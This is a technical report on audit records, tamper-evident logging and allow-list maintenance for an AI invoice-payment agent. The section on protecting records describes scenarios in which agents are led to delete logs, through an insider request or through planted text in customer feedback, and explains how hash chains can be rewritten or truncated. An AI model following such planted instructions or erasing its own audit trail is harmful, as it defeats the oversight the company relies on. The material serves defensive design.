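Suppose also that version 11 of the list mistakenly accepted any account number that read_invoice returned. The owner found the mistake in the review of 5 October and published version 12. The company wants to find every payment that went through under the faulty rule. If each record includes the list version, one search finds them all. Otherwise the company can only search by date, which is unreliable because some copies of the gateway may have used a cached version 11 for several minutes after the change.

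Conversely, if the owner later lowers the limit from 500 to 300 euros, an old payment of 480 euros will look as if the gateway let a violation through. The version number helps only if the company also keeps the old versions of the list.

The supplier register has the same problem, so the record stores the account number that the gateway used for the comparison. If S-2071 does move to account 77350164 in November, an investigator who looks only at the current register will conclude that the gateway refused a correct payment.

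Without the user's identity, the record shows only that the invoice agent made a call. If three clerks can start the agent, an investigator may be able to work out which one did by comparing login times, but not if two were logged in that morning. The company also cannot tell a clerk's run from one started by someone who should not have had access. If the gateway allowed a fraudulent payment, it would be hard to find the other runs the same person started.

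Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. A call has a valid credential, but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without a credential, because it passes every formal check. The bank's log wouldn't help, since every payment arrives with the same company key.

### The federal standard for audit records

The most widely cited general standard is control AU-3 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AU-3 requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, subjects or objects involved. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the current text. STIGViewer's *Content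 of Audit Records* gives examples of what a record can contain, such as time stamps, addresses, user or process identifiers, and signs of success or failure.

Applied to the refused payment, AU-3 might produce a line like this:

```text
2026-10-14T07:12:44Z payments-gateway-1 invoice-agent clerk-17 send_payment denied
```

This line arguably covers all six items, but it omits the account number, the task, the tool's definition, and the rule that led to the refusal.

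Companies can use an extension, AU-3(1), to add what is missing. CSF Tools' *AU-3(1): Additional Audit Information* lists the access control rules that the system invoked as one possible addition. FedRAMP includes this extension in its Class C and Class D baselines but not in Class B. Even in those baselines, the organisation decides what to add, so a company could comply without recording a list version. Another extension covers the parameters of a user's queries, but only for data sets that contain personal information, and no FedRAMP baseline includes it.

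The catalogue also leaves open whether to record refused calls. Under control AU-2, the organisation chooses which events to record and has to explain why its selection would be adequate for an investigation. A company that left out refused calls would find its selection hard to justify.

The catalogue is more precise about time. Control AU-8 requires time stamps that use Coordinated Universal Time, have a fixed offset from it, or include the local offset. The record above uses Coordinated Universal Time, so an investigator can compare it with the bank's log without guessing whether summer time applied.

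### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. The format describes each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of named attributes. The project's conventions for generative AI include an operation called execute_tool. In one of its examples, a recorded conversation contains a tool call with an identifier, a name and arguments, followed by a response with the same identifier and the result.

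OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists additions in five successive releases, including tool definitions and call details in version 1.38, separate conventions for MCP in 1.39, and a requirement in 1.41 to put the tool's name in the name of an execute_tool span. In June 2026, the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, they were still marked as under development and had no official release there. A company that takes its audit record's field names directly from the conventions may have to change them later.

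The larger problem is that the conventions describe how software ran, while an audit record must also show why the gateway let it run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 version) lists eight operations, from chat to execute_tool, and none of them is an authorisation decision. A refusal could be recorded as an error, since a failed operation must have an error type, but the examples are technical, such as a timeout or an invalid certificate. The company would have to add its own attributes for the verdict, the matched entry, the list version and the approver.

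Spans also suit performance monitoring better than auditing. The conventions mark some attributes as important for sampling, the practice of keeping only some spans. Software normally exports a span when the operation ends, so a crash after the bank has paid can lose the span along with the result. The gateway should therefore write audit records separately and keep all of them. It can still include the trace identifier in each record so that an engineer can move between the record and the trace.

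### From request to outcome

Zhu and Wang describe the record closest to what the invoice agent needs. They want every decision to be traceable along a chain: the user's request, a certificate, the policy, the list of visible tools, the tool call, the decision and the outcome. The certificate is a short-lived record of what the system understood the request to permit. It includes a hash of the request, the types of action allowed, limits on resources and effects, a confidence score, an expiry time and the method used to produce the certificate.

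The paper defines a complete trace as nine items: the request hash, the certificate, the policy for the session, the visible tools, the tool, its arguments, the decision, the reason and the outcome. The visible tools are a useful addition for an agent whose tool list changes during the day. If lookup_supplier was missing from the model's list when it handled INV-5561, that would explain why the agent never checked the supplier's account.

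The nine items do not include an approver or the time of the call, which the invoice agent's record needs. The full design also ties each certificate to a version of the policy and of the tool registry, but the tested prototype does not yet do this. Its traces could therefore have the same gap as a record without a list version.

Zhu and Wang measure completeness as the share of traces that contain all the required fields, and they note that this shows only whether the fields are present. A trace that names the wrong user would still count as complete. The company should therefore ask someone who did not build the gateway to explain a few refusals using only the records.

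| Source | What it covers | What the invoice agent's record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Type, time, place, source, outcome, identities | Task, arguments, definition hash, matched entry, list version, approval |
| OpenTelemetry | Tool calls, arguments, results, errors, timing | Verdict, matched entry, list version, approval |
| Zhu and Wang | Request, policy, visible tools, call, decision, reason, outcome | Time of the call, approval, and the list version that the prototype lacks |

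### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

The best-known figure is from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata, which sells identity software for agents, reports the same figure as the share who could trace actions to a "human sponsor". That condition is stricter, because a payment traced to a scheduling program has not been traced to a person. The share who can name a person every time may therefore be lower than 28%.

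Strata commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's researchers analysed the answers. In September and October 2025, 285 IT and security professionals responded online. Strata has an obvious interest in the result, and the figure is now about a year old.

The survey's full answers suggest that most of these organisations had gaps in this kind of accountability. They do not support Surapani and colleagues' conclusion that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that another 46% could trace actions in some of their environments, 16% were unsure and 9% could not trace them at all. The survey also counted respondents, not deployments. It found that 43% used audit logs that include the context of an action, and 19% had neither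 these nor end-to-end tracing of sessions.

### Authorisation and intention

Even a complete record may not show what the clerk wanted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that whoever held a particular key signed a message from proof that a person understood and intended a specific effect. A signature can reliably provide the first but cannot provide the second, because a language model chose the steps between the instruction and the call, and its reasoning leaves no cryptographic trace.

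More signatures do not close this gap. Surapani and colleagues describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, in which the software records a person's authorisation at the start of a session and each agent then signs its own step. Anyone with the right public key can check the whole chain of signatures later. Like aiAuthZ's signatures, that chain would be valid even for the call to pay account 77350164.

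NIST's control for this kind of proof, AU-10, requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. The invoice agent is such a process, so a company could satisfy the control without showing that the clerk wanted the payment. Zhu and Wang avoid this difficulty by defining intent as what the user asked for, not as a state of mind. Their system can then test whether a call fits the words of the request, but a vague request will fit many calls the user would have rejected.

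Surapani and colleagues see two ways to narrow the gap. One is to prove formally that an action must fall within the original instruction, which is hard to imagine for "pay the invoices that are correct and due". The other is to ask a person about each important call. If the screen showed the clerk the account and the amount before she approved, the record is much better evidence that she wanted that payment. It still does not prove that she read the screen, and the participants in Yan's analysis often approved actions that went beyond their request.

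The field names should reflect this difference. In the record above, clerk-17 is the "user" because she started the task. The "approver" field is only for someone who saw the call itself, and here it is empty.

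## Protecting the records and keeping them long enough

The record of the refused payment helps only if it is intact when someone asks about INV-5561. An attacker who gets a payment through will want to remove the traces, and could make an agent with access to the log do it.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", a request that takes no technical skill. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

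The attacker could also be an outsider. In an example from *AEGIS*, the paper on the tool-call firewall, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the model to write a database query that also deletes a table called audit_log.

An agent that can add records to the log could write that clerk-17 had approved a payment she never saw. So only the gateway should write to the log, from a host where the agent has no credentials. The agent should not be able to read the log either, because the records contain details about other suppliers that the allow list prevents it from seeing.

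An attacker might take over the gateway, so the storage system should accept new records from it but refuse changes and deletions until the retention period ends. Ideally, different people administer the gateway and the storage. If another agent clears out old files, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### A hash chain with three records

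Separate storage makes the log harder to change. A hash chain makes many changes visible. With each record, the gateway stores a hash computed from that record and the hash before it:

```text
h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which the allow list also uses for tool definitions. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same output. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

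| i | Record i | Input to H | Stored h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow read_invoice, INV-5561 | 0000 and record 1 | 8c1e |
| 2 | Deny send_payment, 320 euros to 77350164 | 8c1e and record 2 | 47d0 |
| 3 | Allow send_email to S-2071 | 47d0 and record 3 | b95a |

Suppose someone changes the account in record 2 to 40112298 to hide the attempted fraud. An auditor recomputes the chain from 0000 and gets 8c1e for the first record, which matches the stored value. For the second record, the auditor gets e213 instead of the stored 47d0, which shows that the log has been changed.

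A more careful attacker also replaces the stored 47d0 with e213. Record 2 now passes, but record 3 fails because its hash depends on record 2's hash. The attacker then has to recompute that hash and every later one. Anyone with write access can do this, since computing H requires no secret. The altered chain is then consistent, but its last hash is, say, 5f77 instead of b95a.

Removing the last records takes even less work. If the attacker deletes record 3, the two remaining records still have correct hashes and the log ends in 47d0, as it did before the agent sent the email. Neither record refers to the deleted one. Deleting records 2 and 3 would remove every trace of the refused payment, and the chain would still pass verification.

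The company can detect both kinds of tampering if it stores the latest hash in another system. If that system holds the note "3 records, b95a", a log that ends in 5f77 or 47d0 must be wrong. The note protects only the records written before it, so a company that copies the hash once a night could still lose a day's records without noticing. The invoice agent makes so few payments that the gateway can send the other system the latest hash after each one.

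Kodathala's aiAuthZ links its records in a hash chain. Its verification function reports the first break in the chain and whether a record is missing, has the wrong predecessor or has changed. Another function returns the latest hash so that it can be stored elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that without such a copy, someone with full access could rewrite the whole log undetected.

If several copies of the gateway write records, the copies must either agree on one order or each keep a separate chain. With separate chains, the company needs an outside list of them, or a whole chain could disappear unnoticed.

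### Signatures and transparency logs

Signatures prevent an attacker from hiding a change by recomputing the hash chain. The gateway signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who can write to the database but lacks the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered records. *AEGIS* combines a hash chain with signatures and gives each agent its own key. These keys belong in the gateway, because an attacker who took over the agent's machine could otherwise sign false records. If an attacker deletes the most recent records, signatures don't reveal the loss, because the remaining records are still valid.

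A message authentication code is a simpler alternative that uses one secret key to both create and check the code, so an outside auditor who can check a code could also have created it. aiAuthZ uses these codes for users' messages, and Kodathala notes that they are weaker evidence for third parties than public-key signatures.

An external transparency log is run by another organisation, accepts only additions and lets outsiders verify that earlier entries are still there. The company sends it only the latest hash, so the operator never sees any supplier's data. An external log is especially useful in a dispute between the company and a supplier, when the company's own administrators might have a reason to change the records. But someone has to compare the company's records with the published hashes regularly, or tampering will go unnoticed.

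Kodathala also issues a receipt for each message the gateway accepts, as a QR code that the user can keep. In tests with eight kinds of handling, including screenshots and compression, 94% of the receipts could still be verified. An ordinary signature over the image file could be verified only if the file was unchanged. A receipt would give the clerk evidence that does not depend on the log. But the code covers only the user, the message and a hash of its content, so it would show that she sent the morning's instruction but would give no information about the payments that followed.

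### Records that were false from the start

None of these methods shows that a record was true when the gateway wrote it. If a bug puts the wrong clerk's name in the user field, the gateway hashes and signs the wrong name, and every later check succeeds.

An attacker who acts through a trusted agent can also leave log entries that look legitimate. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries carry the agent's identity, which delays discovery.

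To find such cases, the company has to compare the log with a source that the gateway doesn't control. For the invoice agent, that source can be the bank statement. Every payment from the agent's account should have an "allow" record with the same account and amount, and every record of a sent payment should match a line on the statement. A payment without a record suggests that someone used the bank key outside the gateway or deleted the record. A daily comparison takes little work and would reveal problems that the hash chain can't detect.

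### Personal data and secrets

The more complete the records are, the more harm they can do if someone steals them. An invoice from a self-employed electrician may include her name, home address and bank account. An email to a supplier may mention that an employee is ill. If the gateway copies all arguments and results into the log, the company has a second copy of this data, which different people may be able to read and which may be kept longer than the original.

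A tool call's arguments can contain passwords or access keys. The gateway should remove these before it writes the record, because an investigator needs to know which credential the call used but not its value. Removing them later would break the hash chain.

For other sensitive values, the company can choose between several methods. The table shows what would remain of account number 77350164 in the record of the refused payment under each method.

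| Method | What an investigator can still establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove the account number | That the gateway refused a payment because of the account | Nobody can tell which account it was or whether the attacker tried it again |
| Plain hash of the number | Whether two records have the same account, and whether a suspected account matches | A thief can recover the number by guessing |
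| Keyed hash, with the key stored elsewhere | The same, for someone with the key | Nobody can read the number directly |
| Field encryption | The full number, for someone with the key | If the company loses the key, it loses the number |
| Restricted access to the plain number | The full number, for authorised staff | Anyone who gets past the access control can read everything |

For the invoice agent, I would encrypt account numbers and give two or three people access, rather than redact them, because the account is the main clue in a fraud investigation. A keyed hash next to the encrypted number would let an investigator search for every attempt to pay the same account without decrypting the whole log. Redaction is fine for details that no investigation is likely to need, such as the electrician's home address.

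### Why a plain hash does not hide an account number

Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, a thief can recover an eight-digit account number from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. There are only 100 million possibilities, so a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. If the thief also has a copy of the supplier register, a few hundred guesses may be enough.

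A plain hash can safely replace a long random value, because nobody could guess the value. It can also safely replace a tool definition, which is not secret.

Adding a random value to each account number before hashing, known as salting, doesn't help much here. If the salt is in the record, the thief needs another ten seconds for each record. Salting also prevents the investigator from seeing at a glance that two records have the same account. A keyed hash avoids both problems as long as the key stays secret, because the same account always gives the same result, but nobody without the key can test a guess.

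### Erasing data without breaking the chain

The company will eventually have to delete some of this data, because the retention period has ended or a person has a right to its erasure. If it removes the account number from record 2, the record no longer matches its hash, 47d0, and the chain looks damaged. The number may also still be recoverable, because anyone who knows the rest of the record can try each of the 100 million possible account numbers until the hash matches.

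Kodathala's design deals with the first problem by storing arguments and results encrypted, while the chain covers only the decision and hashes of the content. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted data, marks the record as redacted and adds a new record of the redaction. The chain stays intact, and an auditor can still see that the gateway made the decision.

Kodathala says that the deleted content can't be recovered, but as explained above, that is doubtful for short values if the remaining hashes are plain. The reason codes can also contain parts of the arguments. One of the paper's examples is `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, and a similar code for a refused email might leave the recipient's address in the chain.

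In a safer design, the company encrypts each supplier's data with a separate random key and puts a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. Once it destroys a supplier's key, nobody can read the data or test guesses against the hash, even with an old backup of the log. Reason codes should contain no values from the call, and the keyed hashes used for searching should stay outside the chain so that the company can delete them too.

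### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification or recruitment, or because it is part of a product regulated under Annex I, such as a medical device. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent, but they would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants.

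| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or offers it under its own name | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

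*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention refused tool calls, hash chains or signatures, so a log might comply and still be of little use in a fraud investigation.

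Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

The Act probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent, but six months would still be too short, because auditors may not discover a fraud until they examine the year's accounts. The company should keep payment records at least until that audit is finished, and accounting law may require longer.

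None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. EUR-Lex lists it as signed on 8 July 2026 and now in force, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says it took effect on 27 July. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

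Systems already on the market or in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment agent that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without being subject to these duties, although replacing its language model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 despite the exemption.

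### Guidance without legal force

The joint guide from May 2026 is not legally binding, but in some ways its recommendations go further than Article 12. It recommends logging tool use and results in a form people can read, recording changes to identities and privileges, and monitoring the agent's internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. It does not set a minimum retention period.

The guide also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent that can call send_payment is hard to reconcile with that advice, even with a limit of 500 euros. An agent that only drafts payments for a clerk to release comes closer to following it.

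Singapore's framework for agentic AI and the work on agent identity and authorisation by NIST, the US standards institute, are also guidance. Neither changes the retention periods in the EU Act. A customer can still make guidance binding by requiring it in a contract. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, mentions US government procurement requirements among the reasons to expect more compliance demands.

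### How much storage the records need

With full-length hashes, the record of the refused payment takes about 1.4 KB. The chain hash and a signature bring it closer to 2 KB. At 2 KB a record, a large organisation whose agents make one million calls a day would need 2 GB of storage a day, or 366 GB for six months (183 days).

Storing the full result of every call raises the storage cost considerably. The prices below assume a single copy stored at $0.02 per GB per month. The company should replace that rate with its own provider's.

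| What the log stores per call | Per day | Over 183 days | Monthly cost once full |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record only (2 KB) | 2 GB | 366 GB | About $7 |
| The record and a 20 KB result | 22 GB | About 4 TB | About $81 |
| The record and a 200 KB result | 202 GB | About 37 TB | About $739 |

Backups add to these amounts, and services that index logs for fast searching usually charge more. The invoice agent needs little storage, since its 1,500 calls a month produce about 3 MB of records, or 360 MB in ten years. The company has better reasons to limit what it stores, including privacy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that repetitive text in agents' logs often makes it hard to find anything useful.

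One remedy is to store each distinct result once and put only its hash in the record. If the company already archives its invoices, the gateway doesn't need another copy of what read_invoice returned, because the hash shows whether the archived invoice is the one the model read. The log should still store the result of lookup_supplier, encrypted, because the supplier register can change.

The company can also delete full results earlier than the records. In the last row of the table, keeping results for 30 days and records for 183 would reduce the total from 37 TB to about 6.4 TB. If the system is high-risk, the company should first check whether the results are part of the logs that the Act requires it to keep for six months.

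## How an allow list goes out of date

The gateway's records will eventually include refusals unrelated to fraud. Each entry in the allow list reflects the tools, work and staff at the time it was written, and all of these can change while the list stays the same. An entry is stale when it no longer matches the tool or the agent's work. A stale entry may cause the gateway to refuse legitimate calls or allow calls that nobody would approve today.

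| What changed | What the stale entry usually does |
|---|---|
| The tool has a new name or no longer exists | Refuses too much |
| The publisher split one tool into several | Refuses too much |
| The publisher merged several tools into one | Refuses too much, then permits too much if the owner only swaps in the new name |
| The tool has a new required argument | Refuses too much |
| The tool has a new optional argument | Permits too much if the entry contains only the tool's name, and refuses everything if it pins the definition |
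| The tool behaves differently behind the same definition | Permits too much |
| The agent has new work | Refuses too much |
| The agent no longer does some of its old work | Permits too much |
| A person has left or withdrawn a permission | Permits too much until the entry expires, then refuses everything |

Merging tools can cause an allow list first to block calls the owner had approved, and then to permit calls the owner had not. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined several tools for reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, into one called pull_request_review_write. A method argument now selects the operation. An allow list with the old names would refuse the new tool. If the owner then adds the new name without limiting the method, an agent that could perform only one of the old operations can perform all of them. Two weeks earlier, GitHub (2025) had told users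 that a missing tool had probably been merged into another or removed from the default set. Those changes were already live on GitHub's remote server, so companies that used it could not choose when to switch.

The agent's work also changes. *Agenra* mentions an open-source app builder whose developers doubled its agent's free-message quota in a single code change. Similarly, the invoice agent's 500-euro limit could become too low as prices rise. Raising a limit is also risky. In one of *Agenra*'s tests, a higher sending quota kept every existing workflow running but also allowed a second approved message.

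When work ends, its entry on the allow list causes no refusals, so nothing reminds anyone that it is still there. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, describes permissions that remain available after the original conditions have changed because nobody renewed or narrowed them. In 28 of 44 incidents of this kind, agents used earlier access for activities the user had not delegated.

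The same can happen when a person's role changes. If clerk-17 moves to the warehouse but keeps her right to start the invoice agent, the agent will still pay suppliers on her instruction. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and usually no mechanism detects this. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, includes a case where an agent shares a confidential file under an approval that is no longer valid. If the owner of send_payment leaves and nobody renews the entry before it expires on 5 April 2027, the check will make the opposite error and refuse payments that should be allowed.

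### How often published tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, with 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and deprecated 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. In an allow list written for the first versions and never updated, about a fifth of the entries would now name tools that their publishers had dropped.

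The effect of the modifications is harder to judge. The study's categories of change include rewritten descriptions, so some of the modified tools probably accept the same calls as before. In packages that people install themselves, the most common changes were new descriptions and new tools. On remote servers, publishers more often changed the description of an argument or added an optional one, perhaps to avoid interrupting the service. Existing calls still work after an optional argument is added, so an owner who waits for calls to fail will miss the change.

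A company also cannot use these figures to estimate how many entries will go out of date in a month, because they compare each server's first and latest versions, which may be weeks or years apart.

In a separate part of the study, Liu and colleagues tested remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, so 48% did not work by the end. The paper's introduction gives the unavailable share as 20.7%, which is actually the fall in percentage points. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems as the servers evolved, based on two common error types. An allow list can't cause or prevent this kind of failure. The gateway allows the call, the server doesn't answer properly, and the outcome record shows an error. Changing the list entry wouldn't help the clerk pay the invoice.

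Neither sample represents all the tools that companies use. The remote servers came from one hosting platform, Smithery, where the researchers searched by keywords such as "browser-automation". The 515 servers were the ones that still ran among 1,461 packages downloaded from npm, a registry for JavaScript software. That sample leaves out servers that companies wrote for their own use, servers published only in other languages' registries, and abandoned packages that no longer start. Liu and colleagues say that servers that need an access key usually change more often, because companies or institutions maintain them. A payment server would need a key, though a bank's payment service under contract may well be more stable than a volunteer's package.

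Changes to a tool can also cause failures without an allow list. Liu and colleagues had a language model make five rounds of changes to 123 servers and ran the same tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's average score for completing the tasks fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while badly formed calls did not increase significantly. After an update, some of the invoice agent's failures may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the new tools. The decision records will help to separate these failures from refusals.

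The evidence from real updates is weaker. Three models scored between 4.1% and 12.3% lower on 50 historical versions of real servers than on the current versions. The updates may therefore have made the tools easier to use, although the researchers take the result as confirmation that evolving tools cause problems.

### What the public registry can and cannot show

The largest count of changes comes from the official public registry of MCP servers, where anyone can publish a server under a name. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. The comparison covered 37,160 version changes, none older than September 2025. For 51.1% of the 8,900 servers, the publisher had changed the description, the software packages or the network addresses at least once.

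| Change | Share of the 8,900 servers | What it could do to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| New server description | 36.4% | Nothing by itself |
| Package added | 11.1% | Nothing for calls to the old package |
| Remote address added | 10.4% | Nothing for calls to the old address |
| Package removed | 9.4% | Leave it with no software to call |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% | Leave it with no server to call |
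| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% | Permit calls to a host that nobody reviewed |

A server can appear in several rows. Kraishan also groups the changes by type, and these groups overlap too. Of the 8,900 servers, 21.0% had an addition and 15.7% had a breaking change, meaning that the publisher withdrew a package or an address. At least one "silent" change, in which the names stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, occurred in 40.6% of servers. The silent figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes every rewritten description, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake.

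The protocol does not notify installed clients when a server moves to another host, as 370 servers did. An allow list entry that identifies the server by its registry name would therefore allow calls to the new host, while one that gives the host's address would refuse them. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine, but a routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry.

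Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Many of these changes may have been corrections to a first release. One server published 1,159 versions, but counting at most 20 version changes per server hardly affected the share that moved host.

The census can't show how often tools change, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. Each of the 72,606 version records has a description of the whole server, its packages, addresses and dates, but doesn't list its tools or their arguments. If the publisher of a payment server renamed the send_payment tool and kept the same description, package and address, the old and new records would match in every field that Kraishan compared. The census would count no change, but every allow list with the old name would now block payments. To find the new name, a company has to query the running server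 for its tools or read the code. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as of the census, so there was no earlier set to compare them with.

The 51.1% is a poor estimate of how many entries are out of date, because it includes new wording that affects no entry and leaves out renamed tools and added arguments.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of having a serious security finding, so these changes may indicate a server's general quality. However, only 56% of a hand-checked sample of findings from Kraishan's scanner were correct, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. Frequent silent changes are a reason to look at a server more closely, but they don't show that a particular update was dangerous.

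### When a valid call changes its meaning

A call can match its allow-list entry exactly and still do something that nobody approved. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. Its create_repository tool makes a new place to store code, and an optional argument called private controls whether other people can see it. When a call gives only a name, version 1.3.0 requests a public repository, but version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, requests a private one. Kim and Kang confirmed this by running both releases and recording the requests, without creating any repositories.

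The upgrade made the tool safer. The danger arises when a model reads the definition from version 1.4.0, leaves out the argument to get a private repository, and the call reaches version 1.3.0. This can happen if an administrator undoes an upgrade, or if old and new copies of the server run side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, it became a request for a public repository. Calls that included "private: true" remained requests for a private repository on both versions.

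An allow list that approves create_repository by name would let all of these calls through. Comparing the definition's hash helps, because the two versions publish different definitions, but the gateway has to compare the definition of the copy that will run the call. If a load balancer sits between the gateway and the copies, the gateway could read the definition from a new copy and its call could go to an old one. An allow list entry that requires the private argument to be present and true is a simpler protection. Refusing any payment call that leaves out the account protects the invoice agent in the same way.

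A tool has more time to change when a call must wait for approval. In another experiment, Kim and Kang used an invented tool whose default recipient changed while the call waited for permission. The model had left the recipient out, relying on the old default. All 12 such calls went to the new recipient, although neither the calls nor the approvals had changed.

Sometimes a tool's code changes but its definition stays the same. A reference server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, had a flaw that let a call create a file it should not have been able to. The repaired release refuses that call but publishes the same definition for the tool. Similarly, in read-only mode, version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub still carried out a call that changed the database, while version 0.22.6 refused it. An allow list entry that pins the older release keeps the flaw in use. A company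 that never updates its tools avoids unreviewed changes but misses the repairs.

Stopping all waiting calls after an update is safe, but it also stops harmless calls. Kim and Kang compared three approaches using six waiting calls to create a repository. After the server changed, three of the calls would still have created a private repository, but the other three would have created a public one. Tying each call to the exact release stopped all six, while approving the whole replacement release let all six run. Kim and Kang's own system examined what each call would do under the replacement and got all six right. However, it needs a reviewed description of how each tool's code works, and in a wider test, 3 of the 32 releases had to go to a person because the code no longer matched the description.

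### Different answers under the same version number

Someone has to call a tool again and compare its answers to find changes that don't appear in its definition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, did this with 59 read-only tools on 16 public MCP servers. They kept each server at a fixed version, sent a set of test calls and stored the answers. They repeated the same calls eleven times over the next eleven weeks. When comparing answers, they ignored details such as timestamps and allowed for tools whose answers had already varied on the first day.

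Seven of the 59 tools changed, although no server's recorded version number did.

| Tools | What changed | Probable cause | Importance for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data | None |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its recommendations, until no answer resembled the original | The service behind the tool | Low, though the model reads the new text |
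| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages about invalid arguments | A reinstallation that probably brought in a different version of a supporting library | Low in this case, but the same route could bring in harmful code |

The last column is a judgement based on the changes described, since the researchers did not grade them. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. They also excluded three apparent changes that came from their own test setup, such as a renamed folder on their computer.

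The cause of the reworded error messages matters more than their wording. The publishers had fixed the servers' version numbers but accepted a range of versions of a library that checks arguments. When the researchers reinstalled the servers, the installer could choose another version from that range. The invoice agent's entry records the version and the definition hash of send_payment, and a change like this would alter neither.

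About one tool in eight changed, but that figure is weak evidence of how often tools become dangerous. Chen and colleagues chose free, read-only tools from publishers with a good reputation, and some of the tools returned only errors. Repeated calls also can't reveal an effect that never appears in the answers. For example, lookup_supplier could start sending a copy of each record to a stranger and still return the same answers to the agent. Another study followed registry descriptions for 89 days, which could not show how the tools behaved.

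In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced real tools with altered ones that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. Without a check, wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks. A check that repeated test calls and refused tools whose answers had changed reduced this to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls did not trigger the altered behaviour. The benchmark counted every task as a success with or without the check, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

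Testing send_payment this way is harder, because each test call would move money. The company could use a test account at the bank, but the tests would show only how the tool behaves with that account.

### Two updates to the invoice agent's tools

Suppose that in November the payments server moves from version 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 and renames send_payment to make_payment. The model receives the new definition and calls make_payment with the registered account and a correct amount. The gateway refuses the call with the reason "no_valid_entry" because the allow list has no entry with that name. If draft_payment, the other way to pay a supplier, comes from the same server, its calls fail too. Even if its definition is identical, its entry still lists version 2.3.1, so the gateway gives the reason "definition_changed".

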